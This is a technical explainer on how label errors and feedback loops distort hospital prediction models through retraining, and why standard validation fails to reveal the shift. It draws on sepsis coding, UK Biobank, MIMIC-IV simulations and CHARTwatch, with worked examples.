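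Errors in a numerical score can be less harmful than errors in a yes-or-no label, because they can be too high or too low and average out. In *Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson’s disease severity from longitudinal speech*, a model explained 98.9% of the variation in severity before its developers added large random errors to the training scores, and 96.3% after. A missed case, however, can only lower the risk a model learns, so collecting more records with the same fault does not help.

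### When the errors fall on one group

When errors are systematic, the formula still applies to each patient, but the error rates differ between patients, which can change their ranking. German hospitals missed about 75% of severe sepsis cases outside intensive care and 61% of those in it. If we ignore false positives, a ward patient with a true risk of 30% would get a learned risk of 7.5%, while an intensive care patient with a true risk of 20% would get 7.8% and so rank higher despite being in less danger.

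Some systematic errors preserve the ranking. If staff missed mild cases more often and the error rate depended only on the patient's risk, low scores would fall furthest but stay in order. Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for errors that affect both kinds of label, under certain conditions. One is that error rates depend only on risk, and the differences between German wards and hospitals showed that hospital records don't meet it.

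The effect in the worked example is much worse if the same number of errors falls on one group. Suppose the hospital has a north site and a south site with equal numbers of patients and equal prevalence. Staff miss 60% of the cases at the south site and none at the north, which is still 30% overall. A south-site patient with a true risk of 0.22 now loses the alert at the first update, because the score falls to 0.198, just below the alert threshold of 0.20. If the model is retrained on a sliding window of new records only, the score falls to 0.088, and south-site patients get alerts only once their true risk reaches 0.50, while alerts at the north site still begin at 0.20.

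This happens only if the model can tell the sites apart. Otherwise, it would average over both and give every patient with a true risk of 0.22 a score of 0.154. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this idea on medical images. In 11 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, they changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative and tested the resulting models on correct labels. They also measured how well a separate model could identify a patient's group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

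When that AUC was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Hospital models often receive age and sex directly, so the groups in their data are at least as easy to distinguish as those in the X-rays. These results also cover only accuracy, so the predicted risks may have shifted in both groups without changing many classifications.

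The research project UK Biobank provides evidence from real label errors. It tested the blood of all its volunteers on enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with blood values in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result does not establish a disease, so some of these gaps may reflect a doctor's reasonable judgement.

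The gaps were systematic. Jeong and colleagues could use features such as age and recent contact with doctors to predict which participants with diabetes-range values had a recorded diagnosis (AUC 0.88). They then trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, and used each to choose which 10% of undiagnosed people to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with blood results in the range for diabetes, 23% fewer in the range for kidney disease and 29% fewer in the range for anaemia than the models trained on blood results.

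Those figures somewhat overstate the effect of the labels, because the two sets of models also trained on different people. A cleaner comparison used the same people for both sets and added abnormal blood results to the recorded diagnoses for one of them. The models trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than the models that also used blood results. In both comparisons, every model chose the same number of people, so the missed cases reflect worse ranking.

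For diabetes, training on diagnoses rather than blood results reduced detection only among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white people with diabetes-range values, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. The model trained on blood results found more because it selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26%. Only about 3% of those selected by either model had diabetes-range values. Part of the gap may also be an artefact of the blood test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar.

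It would be hard to predict which group wrong labels will disadvantage. Doctors recognised anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the most deprived areas, even after adjustment for severity. Training the model on blood results helped men and people under 55 most.

Underestimation of this kind also appears in simulations of unequal testing. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, found that the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted. In the formula, a ρ1 of about 0.25 would produce this ratio if there were no false positives.

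Some systems flag a fixed share of patients, such as the top 20%, instead of everyone above a threshold. Random label errors then make little difference, because the order of patients stays the same. Systematic errors can still push one group down the list. An update to an emergency department model gives an idea of how far a group can fall, although new laboratory inputs caused the shift, not wrong labels. Siddappa and colleagues found that, among Medicaid patients (those with US public insurance for people on low incomes) who had no laboratory results and were later admitted, the share flagged fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. Freezing the original model's scores for patients without results did not solve the problem, because patients with results moved above them in the ranking.

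### Can retraining on predicted labels help?

In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) prove that a model trained on faulty labels can improve by learning from its own predictions. This seems to contradict the worry about learning from faulty labels. They train a model on the faulty labels, replace every label with the model's yes-or-no prediction, and train again on the same records. This can work because the first model averages over many labels. If errors are random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar records, so the model can correct many of the wrong ones.

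In one simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%, but it brought no improvement when the two classes were closer together. Another test used photographs of everyday objects whose labels had been randomised to protect privacy. At the strictest privacy setting, only 32.6% of the given labels were correct, compared with 59.3% of the first model's predictions. Retraining on all the predictions raised accuracy on new images from 57.8% to 60.1%, while retraining only on images whose prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%.

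The proof applies only when each label has the same probability q of being wrong, independently of the others, and q is close to one half. A straight boundary must also separate the two classes perfectly. With d features, the number of records must be at least of the order of d/(1 − 2q)² times a logarithmic term, and at most of the order of d²/(1 − 2q)². Das and colleagues think the upper limit may be an artefact of their proof.

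Hospital records don't meet most of these conditions. The errors in the German sepsis code were systematic and mostly in one direction. Because sepsis is uncommon, only about 2% of all the labels were wrong, far below one half. Even with perfect labels, no boundary can separate patients who will deteriorate from those who won't, because some patients with a 22% risk deteriorate and most do not.

In the worked example, 22 of 100 patients with a true risk of 0.22 deteriorate, and staff record about 15 of them, so the recorded labels are right for about 93 patients. A model that predicts deterioration only when the estimated risk is above 50% would label all 100 as negative and be right for 78. If those predictions replaced the recorded labels in retraining, the next model would estimate almost no risk for such patients.

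*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) removes some of these obstacles. Its analysis allows the classes to overlap and covers several rounds of retraining. Its method keeps the given labels, combines each one with the model's prediction to calculate the probability that the true label is positive, and retrains the model on a value derived from that probability. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed the simpler ones when label errors were common.

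But this method also assumes that errors are independent, random and equally likely in both directions, and its ideal version requires knowing the error rate. A hospital that knew its error rates, and knew the errors were random, could undo the shift directly by solving the learned-risk formula for the true risk. If the errors are systematic, the model's predictions contain the same fault as the labels. At the south site in the example, a model fitted to the new records gives low scores to patients in real danger, so using its predictions to correct the labels would relabel as negative many of the cases that staff did record.

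## How a model's own advice corrupts the labels it learns from next

The label errors described so far arise whether or not a hospital uses a model. Once a model is in use, its alerts can also make labels misleading, because they change what staff do and therefore what happens to patients. Retraining then uses those outcomes as if the model had not affected them.

The direction of the effect depends on how staff respond to a high score. If they withhold treatment, a false alarm can bring about the death it predicted, and the next model predicts death for more patients of that kind. If they increase treatment, a correct alert can prevent the outcome, and the next model underestimates the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a positive feedback loop, meaning only that it reinforces itself, and the second a negative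 feedback loop.

### When a false alarm comes true

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the first loop with a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, survival among similar patients has fallen further, and the retrained model estimates their chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no recent transplant patients who received it.

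Doctors can create the same loop without a model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes how a judgement that treatment is futile looks correct once treatment stops and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* applies the argument to tests that use brain activity to predict a patient's recovery. If every prediction of a poor outcome leads to that outcome, false positives look like correct predictions in the data developers use to refine the test.

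In these cases the hospital records the death correctly, but the label misleads because the patient would have survived with treatment, and nobody can observe that outcome. An incorrect label can have the same effect on retraining, for instance if a doctor trusts a false sepsis alert and enters sepsis as the diagnosis.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen and colleagues, 2019) warned that a prediction could influence treatment in a way that reinforces the prediction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) cite that paper in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* and simulate the effect. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. Only false alarms like this can change a label. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient receives treatment and dies anyway,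 so the record is the same as it would have been without the model.

Let y be the outcome that a patient would have with ordinary treatment (1 for death, 0 for survival) and ỹ the recorded label. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give this rule:

- If y = 1, then ỹ = 1.
- If y = 0 and the model flags the patient, then ỹ = 1 with probability p, and otherwise ỹ = 0.
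- If y = 0 and the model does not flag the patient, then ỹ = 0.

The probability p covers both the chance that staff follow a false alarm and the chance that following it causes the outcome. The 2020 study treats p only as clinicians' trust in the model.

In the learned-risk formula, the rate of false positive labels (ρ0) is p for patients above the alert threshold and zero for those below it. A flagged patient with a true risk of 0.22 therefore gets a learned risk of 0.22 + 0.78p. This is 0.30 if p is 0.1, and 1 if p is 1, because every flagged patient dies in that case. The retrained model then learns to predict its predecessor's alerts rather than what would happen to patients with ordinary treatment.

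The simulation repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a model on unaffected records and set the threshold to give a chosen FPR, often 20%.
2. Run the model on a new batch of patients and change the labels of false alarms according to the rule.
3. Update the model on the new batch, either alone or together with earlier records.
4. Reset the threshold so that the FPR, calculated from the available labels, returns to its target.
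5. Test the model on separate patients whose labels it cannot affect, then return to step 2.

The loop was stronger when Adam and colleagues left the threshold fixed, but resetting it in step 4 still cannot hold the true FPR at 20%, because the changed labels hide the false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die with ordinary treatment and 900 would survive. With an FPR of 20%, 180 of the 900 receive false alarms. If all 180 die, the hospital records 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so the FPR appears to be zero. To bring it back to 20%, the team lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. Together with the original 180, the model now flags 324 of the 900, a true FPR of 36%.

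This arithmetic assumes that the team uses only the newest batch to set the threshold and that the model continues to rank patients in the same order. If r is the target FPR and f is the current true FPR, the next update gives:

new true FPR = r + p × (1 − r) × f

The table shows the results for a target of 20%.

| Share of false alarms that come true (p) | At the start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates | Long run |
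|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

If every false alarm is recorded as a real case, the rate climbs until the model flags everyone. If half are, it levels off at a third. In practice, keeping the original records in the calculation would slow the climb, and any damage to the model's ranking would make the problem worse.

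The loop is an example of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Researchers in this field study whether repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that stays the same when developers refit it to the data it helped to produce. A stable model can still be a poor one. Retraining settles on a stable model in every row of the table, and in the first row that model flags every patient.

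### Simulations of error amplification

Both studies by Adam and colleagues used intensive care records from the MIMIC-IV database. The 2020 study covered 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours, with 47 features per patient and mortality of about 10%. The feedback was simulated, because no doctor had seen the models' predictions. The main results also assume that every false alarm comes true (p = 1), which the 2022 study calls a worst-case analysis, equivalent to letting the model make decisions on its own. The results therefore show how the feedback loop behaves and how bad it could become, but they do not estimate how large the effect would be in a real hospital.

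Adam and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the earliest patients, and either left it fixed or updated it every year until 2019. The updated model performed much better than the fixed one without the feedback loop, but worse with it. A hospital could therefore lose accuracy to data drift if it never retrains and to error amplification if it does. In a separate test with logistic regression, the false positive rate kept rising even though the AUC stayed stable.

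#### Which records the update uses

In the 2020 study, which compared several ways of updating a logistic regression model, the update method affected how fast the FPR rose. The FPR rose most when each update made one small adjustment using only the newest batch. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it because it adapted fastest when the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008. The FPR rose most slowly with methods that kept the original training records, which predate the model and so cannot contain its mistakes.

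The 2022 study then updated a small neural network after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new records, keeping the total amount of new data the same. When each refit used all the records so far, update frequency made no significant difference. When each refit used only a sliding window of recent records, more frequent updates did significantly more damage once the original records had dropped out. By then a larger share of the training labels was wrong, and each new model could add its own mistakes to the next batch.

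Accumulating correct labels can sometimes repair the damage. Adam and colleagues also generated artificial patients with ten features that had a simple relation to the outcome. The models deteriorated at first but recovered as more data arrived. Adam and colleagues attribute the recovery to the simplicity of the task, since even a modest number of correct labels was enough to find a good solution.

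#### Clinicians' trust

If clinicians overrule some false alarms, fewer labels change. Adam and colleagues simulated doctors who followed the model in 50% to 90% of cases and otherwise used their own judgement. The false positive rate rose more slowly than when doctors always followed the model. The simulated doctors also raised false alarms of their own, at rates from 1% to 20%, but this made little difference.

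In another version of the simulation, doctors trusted the model less when its false positive rate (FPR) was higher. If the FPR was 30%, they followed the model 70% of the time. This slowed the rise for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, but not for the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose at each update, which lowered its FPR on the original training records. Because the simulation used those records to determine trust, the doctors trusted the model more.

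Real doctors would find it harder to adjust their trust, because they would not know the model's false positive rate on unaffected records. They would see the model predict a death and then see the patient die, so a false alarm that came true would look like a correct prediction. Experience could therefore increase their trust in a model that was getting worse.

#### The choice of threshold

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the 2022 study, this gave a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.19 on the MIMIC-IV data. Adam and colleagues recommend instead that clinicians first set a minimum acceptable score. Developers would then simulate several updates at each threshold that meets the minimum and choose the one with the best average performance. If they had too little data for these simulations, they would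 choose the threshold with the lowest FPR.

The researchers tested the simpler version, with an FPR of 0.09. After 2002, it performed better on average than maximising F1 at every update, both for a network with one hidden layer and for one with four. The four-layer network even ended with a better F1 score than the version repeatedly reset to maximise F1.

The size of the two error rates relative to mortality helps explain the gap. With a mortality of 10%, an FPR of 0.19 means 171 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and an FPR of 0.09 means 81. If every false alarm becomes a death in the training data, the first threshold adds more deaths than the 100 that would have occurred anyway. However, the stricter threshold also flags fewer of the patients who are in real danger.

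Adam and colleagues also tested smaller values of p. They compared a model with an FPR of 0.2, where half of the false alarms produced wrong labels, with a model with an FPR of 0.1, where all of them did. Both had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. Its remaining false alarms were scattered at random among those that produced wrong labels, and they presumably supplied correct labels for similar patients, which would keep the learned risk from rising as far. The comparison suggests that the worst-case results may overstate the damage by more than the number of wrong labels would imply.

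#### The choice of model

The 2022 study compared logistic regression with neural networks of one to four hidden layers. At an initial false positive rate of 0.1, there was no clear pattern. At 0.2, logistic regression performed best at the start and deteriorated much less than the deeper networks. Without error amplification, the four-layer network overtook logistic regression once it had enough data. The network's flexibility helped it learn from correct labels but also let it fit wrong ones closely.

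Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, are standard techniques for restraining a network, and they reduced the damage substantially. Adam and colleagues advise developers to compare models by their average performance over several simulated updates, because a comparison on unaffected records could favour the model that the loop would damage most.

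### When a correct alert prevents the outcome

The second loop begins with an alert that works. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The hospital record then shows high-risk features and no event. Although accurate, this label is misleading for training an early warning model, which needs to estimate what would happen to a similar patient without the alert.

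Contamination bias occurs when a model's advice corrupts the labels it later learns from. Adam and colleagues left it out of their 2022 definition of error amplification because they consider it a different phenomenon that needs different remedies.

Let e be the share of correct alerts that prevent the outcome, or the effective intervention rate. If a hospital retrains only on records from after the model went live, a patient whom the previous model flagged gets this score:

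learned risk = (1 − e) × risk without the alert

Patients below the alert threshold keep their original scores after retraining. Above it, more patients stop triggering alerts when the alerts are more effective. With a threshold of 0.20, if alerts reduce risk by 10% (e = 0.1), patients whose risk without the alert is between 0.20 and 0.22 stop triggering them. If alerts halve the risk (e = 0.5), that range extends to 0.40.

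Error amplification can grow until the model flags everyone. Contamination bias tends to limit itself, but patients are harmed in the process. Suppose a group has a 35% risk of deterioration without alerts, and alerts prevent half of those cases. With alerts on, 17.5% of the group deteriorate. A model retrained only on those records scores these patients at 0.175, which is too low to trigger alerts. Without alerts, the rate returns to 35%, and the next retraining restores them. Each time the alerts are off, about 17 more patients in every 100 deteriorate.

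Training on a longer history of records slows this cycle. Suppose the hospital starts with 10,000 records from before deployment, adds 2,000 at each update and refits the model on all of them. The group's score would then take about 30 updates to fall from 0.35 to 0.20.

Contamination bias can also change the ranking of patients, because some conditions respond to treatment better than others. Suppose one group has a 40% risk from a treatable infection, and alerts prevent half of the outcomes. Another group has a 30% risk from a disease that staff cannot treat. The retrained model scores the first group at 20% and the second at 30%, so it ranks the patients whom alerts help most below patients whom alerts cannot help.

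#### Simulations at two hospital systems

The largest simulation of contamination bias used 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues gave the detailed results in a 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, and published the study in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They simulated three scenarios, using effective intervention rates from 5% to 75% and setting each model's threshold to give a sensitivity of 90%.

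In the first case, a hospital retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care. According to the published paper, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. In the preprint's main example, which used the Boston data and an effective intervention rate of only 5%, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the false positive rate rose from 56% to 73%. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three rounds, as expected from a self-limiting loop. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

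Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 without intervention, 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5% and 0.41 at a rate of 50%. The loss at 5% is surprisingly large for such a low rate. If prevented deaths alone were responsible, the tenfold increase in the rate should have made more difference.

One possible reason is that the main simulations also include neglect. Vaid and colleagues assume that staff pay less attention to patients the model scores as low risk, and that 1% of those who would have survived die as a result. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model. At 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity, an effective intervention rate of 5% prevents 45 deaths, and neglect causes 40 others. Because those 40 patients had low scores, a model that must detect 90% of deaths may have to flag many more people.

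Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their headline figures combine the effects of retraining and neglect. They also criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. Their assumption of 1% is much milder than assuming that every false alarm comes true, but it still adds deaths that would not occur with contamination bias alone.

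The second scenario shows that one model can affect the labels of another. The Mount Sinai hospitals first use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then develop a new model to predict death. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. The kidney model prevented 18 of these 404 deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at a rate of 50%. The new model's AUC fell from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83, while its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% rate and to 0.54 at the 50% rate. The published paper reports a specificity loss of 8% to 15%.

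A new model can therefore learn from affected labels even if nobody has retrained the older one. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital to show that researchers evaluating new models can also get paradoxical results if they ignore existing early warning systems.

In the third scenario, the kidney and mortality models run at the same time. When staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, so the simulation treats the other model's existing prediction as invalid. Of 23,053 predictions, 259 became invalid when staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, and 12,803 became invalid when they acted on 75%. The share of all predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. This scenario concerns the predictions rather than the labels, and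 it probably overstates the problem, since many changes in care would leave the other prediction roughly right.

### Evidence from CHARTwatch

Evidence from a deployed system suggests a much smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, the Toronto warning system, to help decide whether to retrain it. They presented the work as a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, and no full paper appears to have followed.

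The team reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, using patients' charts and a survey of the clinicians who received them. Clinicians had expected the prediction for 36 alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act afterwards. These answers suggest that an accurate alert may not change a patient's outcome because staff may already know the patient is in danger or may not believe the alert.

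The researchers then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and considered 10% the closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimated that contamination bias would lower the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up over time. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 1%, five retrainings would bring it down from 0.768, its value in live use, to about 0.73.

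In Vaid and colleagues' main example, by contrast, a rate of only 5% lowered the AUC by 9.5% after one retraining. The Toronto study looks at an ordinary ward, not intensive care. The simulations may also differ in how they handle neglect, which the Toronto poster does not mention.

The 10% figure is uncertain because it depends on a small number of patients. In earlier live use, about 27% of CHARTwatch alerts preceded a recorded deterioration. If the same was true of these 100 alerts, an effective intervention rate of 10% would mean about three prevented events. Reviewers also had to judge whether those patients would have deteriorated without the alert, which they could not confirm from a chart.

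Another result suggests that the true rate could be higher. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the system. If CHARTwatch flags 70% of the patients who would otherwise die unexpectedly (a sensitivity used in the poster's simulations), alerts would have to save about 37% of those flagged patients to produce that fall. A rate of 10% would reduce deaths by only 7%. The comparison is loose because other changes on the ward may have contributed to the fall and the model's label also includes events other than death.

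CHARTwatch could also amplify its own errors, because its alerts can influence the staff who decide on transfers. Pou-Prom and colleagues trained the model on a label that includes several kinds of transfer, among them transfer to palliative care. If a false alarm leads a cautious doctor to move a stable patient to intensive care, the hospital records a deterioration and the alarm looks correct.

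The same could happen with palliative care. Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian health magazine, reports that the hospital added palliative care doctors to the notifications for high-risk patients. The doctors ask these patients which treatments they would want, such as a ventilator, before a crisis leaves no time to discuss it. This conversation can be a good reason to send an alert, but if more patients then choose palliative care, the recorded rate of deterioration rises. The hospital could also count fewer deaths as unanticipated without anyone living longer. There is no evidence that either effect occurred, and the Toronto poster doesn't estimate how many transfers the alerts caused.

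### What decides the size of each loop

The number of labels that each loop changes in a batch of records depends on how many patients the model flags and how often an alert changes what happens to them:

- Error amplification: patients without the outcome × FPR × p
- Contamination bias: patients with the outcome × sensitivity × e

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without the model, which correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 other patients. In the worst case of error amplification, every false alert leads to a recorded case, and the total nearly doubles. If only 5% of false alerts do so and 10% of correct alerts prevent the outcome, false alerts add 4.5 cases on average and correct alerts remove 6. The recorded total is then 98.5, so the outcome rate barely changes even though about ten labels no longer reflect what would have happened without the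 model.

Error amplification is potentially worse for rare outcomes, because more patients can receive a false alarm. Adam and colleagues point out that a false positive rate of 1% can corrupt 0.99% of all labels if 99% of patients do not have the outcome, but only 0.01% if 1% do not have it. No single false positive rate is therefore safe for every model. Contamination bias, by contrast, cannot remove more cases than the model correctly flags.

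The values of p and e depend on the outcome and on what staff can do about it. A false alarm can easily change a transfer decision or a diagnosis that the same doctor records, but it can change tomorrow's laboratory result only if staff treat the patient differently. Balcarcel and colleagues consider feedback especially likely when there is a long gap between prediction and outcome, since staff then have more opportunity to intervene. A model that identifies a condition the patient already has cannot prevent that condition, so Vaid and colleagues consider such models immune to contamination bias. They add that these models can still affect later prognostic models if sicker patients receive care sooner.

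An accurate model can still make self-fulfilling predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it now reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients then die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look better than before.

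Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If treatment helps all patients but the hospital now gives it only to those with a good prognosis, the model's AUC stays the same or rises. If the hospital instead gives a helpful treatment only to high-risk patients, the AUC falls. In that second case, if the hospital previously treated no one, its high-risk patients are now safer even though its model appears less accurate.

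A long history of records from before deployment dilutes both effects, as it does other label errors. Expanding a model to more wards strengthens the effects, because it increases the number of affected records and leaves fewer patients whose outcomes the model did not influence.

Hospitals rarely know p or e. To estimate them, they would have to record which alerts staff acted on, and the published paper on the three scenarios concludes that such records may be necessary to keep predictive models viable. These records would show only that a doctor changed a patient's treatment after an alert. The hospital would still have to estimate what would have happened without the change, for instance by comparing similar patients or withholding alerts for some patients.

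## Why validation does not reveal the shift

Even if developers test a model before launch and repeat the tests on every retrained version, a shift in its recommendations can go unnoticed for three reasons. First, retraining replaces the model that passed the launch tests. Second, the records used to test each new version contain the same errors as the records used to train it. Third, the usual performance figures are averages, which can hold steady while individual patients gain or lose alerts.

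### Tests before launch

A hospital that retrains its model once a year will be using the third retrained version by the fourth year. The launch results don't apply to that version because it didn't exist yet.

The evidence available at launch is often limited. HealthDay (2026) describes a review of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. The reviewers could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

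A silent trial is a stronger test than a test on old data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a condition in which blocked urine makes an infant's kidney swell. In the silent trial, the model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent trial datasets.

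But clinicians don't see the model's output during a silent trial, so neither feedback loop can start, and the trial cannot show how the model will change the hospital's records once staff act on its alerts. The trial can also miss label errors if the team judges the results against the hospital's ordinary labels. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how researchers run them.

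Tests after launch can include the effects of alerts, but their results are hard to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, and alerts prevent a tenth of the outcomes. The records then show a rate of 27%, so the model appears to overestimate risk even though its alerts helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. They also show that good performance on historical data, even from other hospitals, does not guarantee that patients will benefit.

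### Tests against the same wrong labels

In the worked example, staff record a random 30% of true cases as negative. A model retrained only on the new records then predicts a risk of 0.154 for a patient whose true risk is 0.22. If the team tests this model on other recent records, about 15% of similar patients have a recorded deterioration, so the prediction looks right.

To see what happens to the other figures, suppose the test covers 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a true risk of 5%, 100 have a risk of 22% and 100 have a risk of 38%. These patients include 100 true cases, of which staff record 70. The table compares the current model, which learned from correct labels, with a candidate that learned from the faulty ones. Both use an alert threshold of 0.20.

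| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 7% |
| Recorded rate of deterioration | 7% | 7% |
| AUC against the records | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Positive predictive value against the records | 21% | 27% |
| Sensitivity against the records | 60% | 38% |
| Patients with an alert | 200 | 100 |
| True cases with an alert | 60 | 38 |

The candidate looks better calibrated because its predictions match the faulty records and the current model's do not. Both models have the same AUC because they rank the patients in the same order.

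The AUC barely reveals that the labels are wrong, either. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that with random errors:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of recorded positives who are not true cases, and β is the share of recorded negatives who are. In the example, α is zero and β is 30/930, or about 0.03, so a true AUC of 0.73 is measured as 0.72. Chance differences between batches of 2,000 records would be larger than this drop.

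The shift does show in the alert rate and the sensitivity. The candidate flags half as many patients, and its sensitivity falls from 60% to 38%. The measured sensitivity is accurate despite the wrong labels, because staff miss the same share of cases among patients with and without alerts. But the team will notice the fall only if it tests both models at the threshold in use. The team may even welcome the change, since the candidate sends fewer alerts and a larger share of them appear correct.

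#### When the fall in sensitivity disappears too

Systematic errors can hide the fall in sensitivity. In the German data, doctors were more likely to name sepsis in patients with many failing organs. Suppose staff at the example hospital likewise record every case among the 100 patients at highest risk but only 40% of cases among everyone else. They would record about 63 cases, 38 of them in the high-risk group.

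A candidate trained on such records gives patients with a true risk of 22% a score of 0.088, so only the high-risk group triggers alerts. It flags 38 of the 63 recorded cases, for a measured sensitivity of 61%, slightly above the 60% measured at launch. Its true sensitivity is 38%. The measured AUC also rises, from 0.73 to 0.82, even though the candidate ranks patients exactly as the original model did.

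The team would be more likely to notice the shift if it compared both models on the same records, because the current model would have a measured sensitivity of 75%. But if staff record none of the cases in the group that loses its alerts, for instance because nobody tests those patients, both models flag the same recorded cases and have the same measured sensitivity. The candidate then seems preferable because it sends half as many alerts.

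#### When wrong labels make a model look worse

Wrong labels can also make a good model look bad. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated tests that used labels extracted from radiology reports. In one, 10% of patients had the disease, and every true case was labelled positive, but so were 10% of the non-cases. Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 would be correctly labelled positive and 900 wrongly. A perfect model would flag only the 1,000 patients with the disease, so its measured sensitivity would be 53%.

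The result depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labels. Chavoshi and colleagues also considered a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a disease prevalence of 30%, and labels that were wrong for 10% of cases and 10% of non-cases. The measured sensitivity is 62% if the model and the labels agree as little as possible. The paper gives 82% if they agree as much as possible, but its definition of measured sensitivity yields 91%. Retraining on faulty labels pushes measured sensitivity towards the high end of this range, because the model learns the same errors that later appear in the test labels.

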